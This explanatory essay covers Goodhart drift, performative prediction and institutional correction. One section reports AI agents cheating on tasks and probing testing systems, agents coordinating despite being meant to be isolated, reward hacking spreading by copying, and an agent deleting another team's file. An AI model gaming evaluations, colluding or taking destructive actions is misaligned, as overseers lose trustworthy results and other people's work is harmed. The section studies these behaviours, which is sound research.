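Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week and a spam filter retrains every couple of hours. By the time the spammers count the week's clicks, the filter has retrained many times, so they should choose emails that will do well against the filter that emerges in response. The slower side is the leader, because it moves knowing that the faster side will adapt. Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the gap in speed is large enough, and under some further conditions, learning reaches the best outcome the slower side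 can get as leader. Most earlier work had assumed that agents respond instantly, which always made the decision-maker the leader.

Groups of ride-hailing drivers have moved first in this way. They logged off together, waited for the pricing software to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

Letting the agents lead can also benefit both sides. In a simple version of one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, software predicts an outcome from a single feature whose average is zero, and each agent can raise that feature by up to 2 units. The correct weight on unaltered data is 1. If all agents raise the feature by *m*, the most accurate weight falls to 1/(1 + *m*²), and each agent gains *m* times the weight.

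| Amount by which every agent raises the feature | Software's best weight | Gain per agent | Extra prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Myopic agents always choose 2, because any positive weight rewards a higher value. Agents who anticipate the software's reaction choose 1, because going further would make the software discount the feature too heavily. These agents gain more than myopic ones, and the software's predictions are better. If agents could raise the feature by at most 1 unit, it would make no difference whether the agents or the software led.

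This example depends on the formula having no constant term. Every agent shifts by the same amount, so software that could subtract a constant would undo the manipulation. Zrnic and colleagues also study a case in which only unqualified agents manipulate, which subtracting a constant could not undo. Both sides again do at least as well when the agents lead, and in some simulations they do better.

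### Restraint takes coordination

The restraint in the example depends on Zrnic and colleagues representing the whole population by a single shared action. In a population of millions, one agent hardly affects the weight the software gives the feature. If everyone else raises the feature by 1, the weight is 0.5, and an agent who raises it by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5. But if every agent raises it by 2, the weight drops to 0.2 and each gains only 0.4. Princeton faced a similar problem when it tried to curb grade inflation alone.

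Foresight therefore does little to limit drift in a large population unless agents can also hold one another to an agreement. Coordination can either reduce drift or increase it. It would let the agents in the table stop at 1, but it also let drivers create a shortage that none could have created alone.

The decision-maker's foresight has mixed effects as well. In the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a predictor to reduce its errors. It can learn, by fitting the present data better, or steer, by making people's behaviour easier to predict. A myopic predictor that keeps retraining on the latest data is optimised only to learn. One that accounts for its own influence can also steer. For example, a video platform might predict viewing more accurately by discovering what people like or by narrowing what they watch. Looking ahead brings the platform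 closer to the best score on its own measure, but if that measure is a poor proxy, it may also take users further from what they want.

### AI agents differ, and they copy one another

Braganza gave every agent an equally strong intrinsic motive, but AI models vary widely in how readily they exploit a measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

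No single rate of exploitation can describe such a population. The two models at the extremes cheat in 0.8% and 62.8% of runs, so if firms divided their work equally between them, about 32% of runs would involve cheating. That average would change if firms then moved to whichever model seemed to perform better. It could fall towards 0.8% if they checked the work carefully, or rise towards 62.8% if they looked only at scores that cheating improves. Because agents differ, selection among them can speed up drift or reverse it.

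A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but rose in four models. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, with agents searching the web for answers less and probing the testing system more.

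Many models also assume that one agent's decision to cheat is independent of another's. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. Agents can also influence one another without any plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading AI models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. With no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

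In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These figures alone would not prove copying, because similar agents might cheat for similar reasons. But Vaid's other experiments varied what the agents saw, which makes copying the most likely explanation.

Copying can greatly increase cheating, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of ten agents on a team has a 2% chance of cheating unprompted. If they act independently, the average number of cheats per team is 0.2, and it is almost impossible for most of the team to cheat at once. If each of the others instead has a 94% chance of copying the first agent to cheat, the average rises to about 1.7, even though no agent is more likely to start cheating. There is also roughly a 10% chance that all ten cheat. Nobody cheats in about 82% of teams, so an auditor who inspected one team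 at random would probably find nothing wrong.

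## What if the environment changes and the system never settles?

A statistical relationship can fail because the world changes or because people start to act on it. Models that assume a stationary environment leave out the first cause. People may also spend most of their time still adjusting, and a model that reports only an equilibrium leaves that period out.

### Monetary targets and the Lucas critique

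In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) reports that an earlier Bank of England paper had judged such relationships accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

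Some of the breakdown had outside causes, including a jump in oil prices, a property boom and crash, and wide swings in interest rates. But Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it into the familiar version about measures and targets.

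Goodhart's comparison is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of change, because the oil shock hit every measure of money while only some were targets. In Britain, according to *The 1981 Budget*, the relationship between narrow money and national income held through the 1970s, but the one between inflation and £M3, a broader measure, did not. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of targeting, because Britain had also adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971 (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). And when a central bank picks the measure with the best record, part of that record is luck, so the relationship would probably have weakened even if nobody had targeted it.

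Goodhart's original wording is also narrower than the popular version. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat targets the temperature it measures, yet the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's remark was about the relationship between something policymakers could steer and something else they wanted.

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a reason to expect such relationships to fail. Economic models of the time had the form

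*y*_(t+1) = *F*(*y_t*, *x_t*, θ, *e_t*)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* includes government policy, *e* is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by changing *x* and keeping θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions about spending and investment, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes θ as well.

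One of his examples is consumption. Suppose people spend 90% of the income they expect in the long run and ignore temporary ups and downs. If long-run and temporary income vary equally, a statistician who compares spending with actual income will find that people spend only 45p of each extra pound. If the government then gives everyone an extra £100 a year permanently, and people believe it will last, each person's spending will rise by £90 instead of the £45 the statistician would predict, even though nobody has gamed anything.

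Lucas accepted that some drift in θ has outside causes, such as new technology. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) similarly models drift in machine learning, writing the drift in each period as an outside term plus a term that depends on the learner's own policy. Lucas also noted that forecasters who kept adjusting their models made good short-term predictions, but argued that this was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

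### Predictors that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* deals only with the second term. It centers on the distribution map, which links each predictor θ to the data distribution *D*(θ) that results from using it. The map never changes, so using the same predictor again in ten years would produce the same distribution.

A predictor is optimal if no other predictor would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data that results from using it. A stable predictor, which retraining leaves unchanged, need not be optimal, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If the bank's predictions had no effect, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the bank's response moves the actual default rate 2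 points in the same direction.

| Predictor | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor exaggerates, which pushes the two groups further apart and makes individual borrowers easier to predict. Both predictors raise defaults in the riskier group above 70%, and neither error score includes a penalty for this. In the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the predictor.

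### One stable point, two different paths

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the predictions change the data. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will take θ minutes, and drivers avoid the road when θ is high. The actual time is 60 − 0.5θ minutes in town A and 88 − 1.2θ in town B. Each day the app publishes the previous day's actual time as its prediction. In both towns, 40 minutes is the only prediction that comes true.

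| Day | Prediction in town A | Prediction in town B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 40.1 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 46.0 |

The error halves every day in town A and grows by 20% every day in town B. An analyst who solved only for the equilibrium would forecast 40 minutes for both towns.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

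ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the predictor. The number γ measures how sharply the error rises as the predictor moves away from the best one, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the traffic example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so ε has to be below 1 for this bound to guarantee that the distance shrinks. It is 0.5 in town A and 1.2 in town B.

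The system can still settle when the limit is exceeded, but this is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues simulated lending with 18,357 real credit records, letting borrowers adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. A method that takes one small step per round also settled when responses were weak, although none of the simulations met the theoretical condition that would guarantee this.

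Smaller steps would help in town B too. If the app moved only halfway from its old prediction to the new travel time, it would go from 42 to 39.8 and then to 40.02. This works because high predictions there lead to low travel times. Smaller steps don't help when predictions are strongly self-fulfilling. If raising a predicted default rate by 1 point raised actual defaults by 1.2 points, a prediction slightly above the stable point would keep climbing, no matter how small the steps, until something else stopped it.

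### A recommender that shifts its users' tastes

Developers usually test a recommender on data collected before its release, when it has not yet influenced anyone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated what can go wrong. An item of content in their simulation is a single number, and so is the user's taste, which starts at 0.2. After *t* recommendations the user's current taste is

(*a* · 0.2 + sum of past content) / (*a* + *t*)

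The smaller *a* is, the more easily content changes the user. After each item, the user says whether they would prefer a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 initial step sizes and scored each by the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds.

The developer's test assumed *a* was 50, but the true value was 5, so real users were much more impressionable than the test allowed for. Test scores and true scores still correlated at 0.8, but the recommender that did best on the test had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available.

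Much of this gap comes from the scoring formula. A round in which content matches taste exactly scores 100,000, and a miss of 0.1 scores about 100, so one nearly perfect round could account for most of the winner's total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the example compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a high correlation across all candidates gives little assurance about the one that scores highest. The true score is also a questionable goal, since it rewards matching whatever taste the user has acquired, including a taste the recommender created.

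### From stability to chaos

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies many forecasters who influence the outcome they are all predicting, like hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. Each forecaster divides a total weight of 1 among several features of the data. In every round, they shift weight towards the features that would have reduced their latest errors. The learning rate η controls the size of the shift, and the collective influence *L* is the sum of the forecasters' effects on the outcome.

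The model has one stable point, which is also optimal. Piliouras and Yu prove that for any given *L* the forecasters converge to it if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, under some technical conditions. They also prove that with two features and any fixed learning rate shared by all forecasters, the system becomes chaotic once *L* is large enough. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting points grow quickly, so long-range prediction is impossible even though the rules contain no randomness.

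In their numerical example the weight on one feature, *p*, follows

*p*_(t+1) = *p_t* / (*p_t* + (1 − *p_t*) · exp[20η(1 + *L*)(*p_t* − 0.7)])

The stable point is 0.7. A small deviation from it shrinks only if η(1 + *L*) is below about 0.48. Piliouras and Yu simulated the chaotic case in this table, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Collective influence *L* | Learning rate η | What happens to *p* |
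|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | Alternates between about 0.9 and 0.5 |
| 14 | 0.05 | Chaos |
| 14 | 0.01 | Settles at 0.7 |

Under equilibrium analysis, the forecasters would end up at the best possible point in every row. But when *p* alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, the average squared error is 19% higher than at 0.7, and all of that loss comes from the path the forecasters take.

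In the theorem on chaos, adding forecasters causes chaos only if it increases their collective influence. Ten funds that split one fund's capital have the same combined *L* as that fund, and a single fund with enough capital can produce chaos alone. The proof also covers only forecasters who all start with the same model and update at the same time.

Narang and colleagues established conditions under which several learners converge to a unique stable equilibrium, a result summarised in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a better idea of when many learners are a problem. It replaces the single measure of total influence in Narang and colleagues' work with a matrix Γ that records who affects whom. The entry Γ_(ij) is the most that learner *i*'s best response can move when learner *j* changes its predictor by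 one unit. The spectral radius of Γ is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per round as it travels through the network, and retraining converges if this factor is below 1.

Suppose 25 learners stand in a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.5. The spectral radius is 0.5, so they converge. If every learner instead affects all 24 others with strength 0.05, the spectral radius is 1.2 and convergence is no longer guaranteed, although each link is ten times weaker. By this measure, a sector where every firm watches the same ranking is more fragile than one where each firm watches a single rival. Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which no learner relying on local information can avoid accumulating losses, at least for a limited period. They do not show that every system above the threshold behaves this way.

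*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for no-regret learners, whose average loss eventually gets at least as low as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It shows that these learners reach an approximate form of stability, even when several of them share an environment. However, the stability applies to a random draw from all the predictors they have used, and the latest predictor may still be changing. Averaging can hide such changes, as in the alternating case above, where *p* averages exactly 0.7 although the forecasters never use that value.

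### Games too complicated to learn

In these models, the forecasters all do the same thing. People who set a measure and people who try to beat it have different interests and many possible moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, examined two players with 50 moves each and payoffs drawn at random. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every move and updates it by

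*Q*_(t+1) = (1 − *a*)*Q_t* + payoff

The payoff is what the move would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. Players choose moves with higher scores more often. The parameter *a* is the rate of forgetting, so a payoff loses half its weight after about 69 rounds when *a* is 0.01 and after one round when *a* is 0.5.

Players' strategies tended to settle when one player's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories long, their strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. A move could be almost unused for a long time and then suddenly become popular. In some runs the strategies varied irregularly for a long time before abruptly settling, so an observer could easily have mistaken the disorder for permanent.

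These results also matter for selection models, because when players forget nothing, the learning rule is the same as the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. Habits that spread by imitation could therefore also keep changing without anyone calculating.

Two later papers extended the finding. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos is possible even when two players have only two moves each, but left open whether its learning rules describe real people. Galla and Farmer argue that the rates of forgetting and responsiveness seen in laboratory experiments lie near or within the chaotic range. Most of those experiments used small games,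 so the argument is an extrapolation. Assuming random payoffs is another weakness, because institutions often design payoffs to make behaviour predictable.

A system that never settles undermines forecasts of a particular end state more than it undermines the claim that collective Goodhart drift occurs. Universities might cycle forever through ways of inflating their rankings, with students worse off in every phase. Researchers could then still make a meaningful prediction about the average gap between proxy and goal, even if nobody could predict which trick universities would use in a given year.

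### When the end point arrives too late

A system that would eventually settle may not have time to do so before its environment changes, in which case its equilibrium indicates at most the direction in which the system is moving. If each revision removes half of the remaining error, four revisions remove more than 90% of it. If each removes a tenth, it takes 22. For a funding formula that a ministry revises once a year, that is 22 years, during which the technology of research, the size of universities and the ministry may all change.

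The policy a model supports can also depend on the time scale. Braganza's long runs supported much weaker competition than the short ones, though agents in the long runs also had an intrinsic motive. A minister with a five-year term and a child starting school would have reason to care about different stages of the system's development.

A system may also have several equilibria. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* found that this was the typical complication when the players' interests were aligned. Stewart and Plotkin's model of science also has both careful and careless stable states. Solving such a model gives the possible outcomes, but which one occurs depends on the system's history. A brief outside shock, such as a few years of very scarce funding, could move a field from one state to the other, and the field could stay there after funding recovered.

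Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put outside change and self-caused change into one model. At time *t* the data are

*D_t*(θ) = (1 − α_t) *D*(θ) + α_t *P_t*

A share α_t of the data comes from a source *P_t* that may change over time but is not affected by the predictor. A larger outside share makes retraining more stable, because the sensitivity only has to be below γ/[(1 − α)β], where α is the smallest outside share in any period. If the app could not influence a quarter of the trips in town B's data, the effective sensitivity would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the predictions would settle. This depends on the data responding smoothly to the predictions. In the lending model with a sharp cutoff and perfect gaming, a few applicants who never responded were enough to remove the stable point.

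The benefit has a drawback if the outside source keeps moving, because the stable point then moves too. Lee and Zrnic bound the learner's total excess loss by a multiple of its initial error plus the total distance the stable point travels. Suppose the stable point moves by 1 unit after every revision. The error can level off at 2 units if each revision removes half of it, and at 10 if each removes a tenth. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when the world changes slowly and poorly when it changes quickly and unpredictably.

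### Does outside change slow the drift or speed it up?

Gaming takes time to learn, and a change in the environment can make what was learned useless. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards might have got nothing if the lender's approval formula had changed every few weeks while he was studying it, because the lender's customers kept changing.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people who game a measure start from nothing after each change in technology, and every year close a fifth of the remaining distance to full exploitation. If the technology changes every 20 years, exploitation at the start of a year averages 75% of its maximum. If it changes every two years, the average is 10%. Models with a stationary environment may therefore exaggerate how far drift goes, especially if they run for a long time, like Smaldino and McElreath's, in which laboratories competed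 under the same rules for a million steps.

But the calculation assumes that a change removes every old trick and adds no new ones. Language models did the opposite in scientific publishing. They made papers, the proxy, easier to produce, and the link between complex prose and quality reversed in AI-assisted papers, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. Reviewers who had relied on good writing as a sign of good work had to find another, even though nobody had set out to defeat their screening.

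Outside change also makes the causes of a failure harder to identify. If a measure of school quality stops predicting how well pupils do later, teachers may have learned to game it, or the job market may have changed. Updating the measure with recent data is reasonable if the job market has changed, but if teachers are gaming the measure, the update gives them a new target. Goodhart's comparison offers a partial test, since a change in the job market should also make an unrewarded measure less predictive, while gaming should not. To use this test, schools would have to keep collecting some results that had no consequences for anyone.

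Which effect is larger depends mainly on who adapts faster after a change. People who game a measure and people who maintain it may adapt at similar speeds, but software could change that. If a ministry revises its formula every January and an AI system finds a way around it in one day, the formula works as intended for one day a year.

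## Can human correction keep pace with the drift?

A ministry whose formula fails within a day can revise it more often, send out inspectors or stop using it. Most models of collective Goodhart drift leave out these corrections. Whether they can keep pace depends on how fast they are relative to the drift, and on how much one institution's failures add to another's.

### Seven institutions can fail where four succeed

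A small model makes the problem easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no measurement. Each of *N* institutions has a gap *g* between its proxy and its goal. The gap grows by *a* units a year because people optimize the proxy. Every unit of gap in another institution adds a further *w* units a year, as when schools that inflate grades make it harder for universities to pick suitable students. Meanwhile staff, inspectors and voters close the gap at a correction rate of *k* per year. If all the institutions are alike, the gap changes at the rate

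*g′* = *a* + (*N* − 1)*wg* − *kg*

As long as *k* is greater than (*N* − 1)*w*, the gap settles at *a*/[*k* − (*N* − 1)*w*]. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1.

| Number of institutions | What happens to each gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 2*a* |
| 4 | Settles at 5*a* |
| 5 | Settles at 10*a* |
| 6 | Grows by *a* every year |
| 7 | Grows ever faster, eventually doubling about every 7 years |

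Each institution corrects itself at the same rate in every row. An auditor who measured only one institution's correction rate would find 0.5 with either four or seven institutions, and would not learn that seven cannot keep pace with the drift.

The result depends on the assumption that every institution affects every other. If the institutions were arranged in a ring and each affected only the next, the gap would settle at 2.5*a* regardless of how many there were. Adding institutions does harm only if it increases the total influence on each one. The gap also grows endlessly only because the equation is simple, since real gaps have limits. The endless growth means that correction fails to stop the drift, but it doesn't show how bad the drift would eventually get.

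AI could raise *a* by making it easier to optimize a proxy. If *a* rises from 1 to 8, the gap for four institutions still stabilizes, but at 40 instead of 5. To keep it at 5, they would have to raise their correction rate, *k*, from 0.5 to 1.9, and if *a* kept growing, *k* would have to keep growing too. A change in *w* can do more damage. If the institutions all came to rely on the same software and *w* rose from 0.1 to 0.17, the gap would no longer stabilize.

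### Late correction and limited staff

Correction usually responds to old information. A school inspectorate that acts on a two-year-old survey will go on tightening its rules for two years after the gap has closed, which creates an error in the opposite direction. To represent this, let correction at any moment depend on the gap τ years earlier. Writing *c* for (*N* − 1)*w*, the gap still settles if the delay is shorter than

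arccos(*c*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *c*²)

With the numbers above, this limit is about 3.1 years for an institution on its own and 2.3 years for a group of four. Beyond the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Stronger correction can cause this by lowering the limit. If the four institutions double *k* to 1, the limit drops to 1.3 years, so a two-year delay that was within the limit now exceeds it. An inspectorate could avoid the problem by taking into account the changes it has already ordered, but it would have to know how much effect they would have.

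Correction also takes people's time. Suppose *a* is 1 and each of the four institutions has enough staff to close at most 3 units of gap a year. In normal conditions, each needs to close only 2.5. But if a shock pushes every gap above about 6.7, the gaps widen faster than the staff can close them, and they keep growing after the shock has passed.

### Replication as a form of correction

Scientists can correct one another by replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds. Smaldino and McElreath simulated replication under conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each one earned a laboratory half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Smaldino and McElreath cite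 an estimate that scientists replicate less than 1% of psychology research.

Their explanation is that some careless laboratories always escape detection, and these end up with the most publications. The simulation's settings suggest that delay is another reason. One of the 100 laboratories closes in each step, so a laboratory lasts 100 steps on average. Replicators choose at random from the latest million papers, and 100 laboratories need at least 10,000 steps to publish that many. Once the literature has reached its full size, roughly 99% of replications must therefore test the work of laboratories that have already closed, too late for a penalty to affect whose methods spread. The simulation's result is therefore weak evidence about how well replication would work if it caught careless laboratories while they were still competing.

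In another version, new laboratories inherited a tendency to replicate. Kohrt and colleagues found a coding error in this version more than six years after the original paper came out. After they corrected it, replications rose to nearly 100% of all studies over about 730,000 steps and then declined again. A replication always earned 0.5, whereas a study of a new hypothesis earned only 0.125 on average at the starting level of effort, because most such studies found nothing a journal would publish. The model rewarded replication by the number of papers, which was another proxy, so laboratories that did quick, careless replications prospered. As effort fell, false positives became so common that a new study earned up to 0.68 on average, and careless new studies took over.

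Replication was more useful in the model by Stewart and Plotkin, in which careful laboratories can also choose better hypotheses. Replication alone did not produce good science there either, but in one pair of simulations, effort collapsed without replication and rose when a tenth of all studies were replications. With a fixed rate of replication, fields became careful from a much wider range of starting points. When laboratories could change their own rate, replication fell to a low level or disappeared. Very high rates could make a careful field careless again, because journals in the model accepted every replication, however little effort went into it.

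### Changing who gets the money

Funders can act faster than hiring committees, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries* examines what they could achieve while committees still judge candidates by their number of papers. In its model, each study costs one unit of money, and at every step ten laboratories apply for a grant and one receives it. When the grant went to the applicant with the most papers, false findings multiplied. A pure lottery slowed the increase but led to the same result. When the grant went to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate, false findings stayed rare, as long as grants were small enough that laboratories needed many of them.

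Reforms to publishing were much less effective without such funding. Publishing negative results helped only when journals accepted them about as readily as positive ones, and peer review helped only when reviewers caught nearly every error. Very good but imperfect reviewers improved the published papers by blocking many false findings, but careless laboratories submitted so many papers that their methods kept spreading. If those reviewers later became less strict, readers would quickly see how far standards had fallen.

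Funders could reduce false findings without identifying the best laboratories. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with a false-positive rate above 30% often reduced the share of false findings by 60%, compared with a pure lottery or funding based on publications. However, the funders in this model know every laboratory's false-positive rate. Real funders look at publications because they lack this information, and an automated measure of rigour could also become a target. The model also drops the earlier assumption that rigorous work takes longer, which probably makes the reforms look more effective than they would be.

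Hiring committees could instead reduce the pressure that causes the drift, which would lower *a* in the small model rather than raise *k*. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Munafò and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which researchers seeking to maximize their career success spend most of their effort on small, novel studies with a statistical power of only 10% to 40%. Committees could change this by considering more of each researcher's work and giving less weight to striking results. But knowing about a remedy is not enough. Braganza points out that journal impact factors and standardized tests remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

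### What audits might cost

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) adds auditors to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. At regular intervals, the auditors pick a laboratory with at least 50 papers and establish how many of its findings are false. They close it if its record is among the worst third. An audit also prompts the laboratory, its parent and its offspring to raise their effort by 5 points on the 100-point scale. The table gives the share of 500 simulations in which science did not collapse into minimal effort.

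| Papers audited | Cost per published paper | Simulations that avoided collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.2% |
| 0.59% | $52 | 18% |
| 1.35% | $118 | 71% |
| 1.94% | $169 | 95% |

A small amount of correction thus made a large difference, but halving that amount lost more than half the benefit. Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year. That covers the auditors' salaries but not the cost of setting up and running the system.

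The timing of the audits also mattered. Laboratories in these simulations began with an effort of 75. When they began at 50 or 10, auditing 1.35% of papers did not prevent collapse in any simulation. A level of auditing that protects a healthy field may therefore be far too low to rescue one that has already declined, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real science may already have declined.

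Almost all the benefit of auditing depended on the assumption that laboratories improve after an audit. When they did not, only 0.4% of simulations avoided collapse. But large improvements worked less well than small ones. With about 1.35% of papers audited, every simulation avoided collapse when laboratories raised their effort by 1 point, but only 9% did when they raised it by 10. Laboratories that improved a lot published less, lost out to careless rivals and left fewer successors. Closing bad laboratories was unnecessary, since 90% of simulations avoided collapse without it.

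### How New York stopped teachers from raising exam scores

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, are a real case where correction worked. Students needed 65 points out of 100 to pass, and teachers at their own school marked the papers. Until 2011, the rules also required a second marking of mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) compared the distribution of scores in New York City with the smooth curve they expected. Too few students scored just below the pass marks and too many just above. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6% of all scores in the core subjects.

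Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011. In May the state's Board of Regents banned the second marking, and it later barred teachers from marking their own students' papers. New York City tried central marking at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all schools in 2013.

| June exams | Near misses raised at schools that joined the 2012 trial | Near misses raised at other schools | Marking rules |
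|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% | Schools mark their own papers and re-mark some near misses |
| 2011 | 17% | 13% | Schools mark their own papers once |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12% | Central marking at the trial schools only |
| 2013 | None detectable | None detectable | Central marking everywhere |

The 2012 comparison is strong evidence that central marking removed what remained of the problem, because the trial schools had no obvious advantage beforehand. Correction started late but was then very fast. Teachers had been raising scores since at least 2001, and a state official admitted in 2011 that the odd pattern had been known for some time. A constant correction rate, like the one in the small model, poorly describes ten years of inaction followed by two years of rapid repair.

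Dee and colleagues think that many teachers raised scores to spare their students the consequences of narrowly failing. Pressure on schools to improve their results does not explain the practice. Schools under that pressure raised 44.1% of near misses, compared with 43.8% at other schools, and performance pay for teachers did not increase the practice. The reform worked because it removed the opportunity to raise scores, which did not require identifying the motive correctly.

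Even an accurate score is only a proxy for a good education. Raising a student's score made them about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics. Ending the practice therefore probably helped some students and harmed others.

### How paper mills survive correction

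Journals have had less success against paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated research and sell it to people who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, retractions every 3.3 years, and the scientific literature as a whole every 15 years. Retractions are therefore growing much faster than the literature but more slowly than suspected fraud. If these rates held for ten years, the number of suspected paper-mill articles per retraction would rise about twelvefold.

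Databases of scientific literature can punish a journal by delisting it, which makes it much less attractive to authors whose universities credit only papers in listed journals. Richardson and colleagues followed a broker called ARDA that guarantees publication in the journals named on its website. Scopus later delisted 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of active Scopus journals overall. Scopus was evidently able to find suspicious journals, but ARDA replaced delisted journals with new ones, and its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus and its competitor Web of Science each delist around 100 journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish paper-mill articles.

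Peer review, which is supposed to catch such papers, was part of the weakness. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who had accepted unusually many articles that later drew retractions or public criticism. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written articles that the journal retracted.

Journals do not always retract a fake after someone notices it. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that readers had reported for sharing images with other articles, and journals had retracted only 34%. Most fakes probably escape notice. The New York Times (2025) reported the research team's estimate that there may be 100 times as many paper-mill articles as the team had identified. If journals retracted a third of the identified articles, they would remove about one fake in 300.

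The growth figures are uncertain because investigators may have become better at finding fakes that were always there. Better detection less easily explains the broker's behaviour. New York's Board of Regents had authority over every school, and a spike at 65 points showed where to look. No single body has that authority over journals, and authors who lose one outlet will pay for another as long as universities reward publications.

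### Does AI speed up the drift or the repairs?

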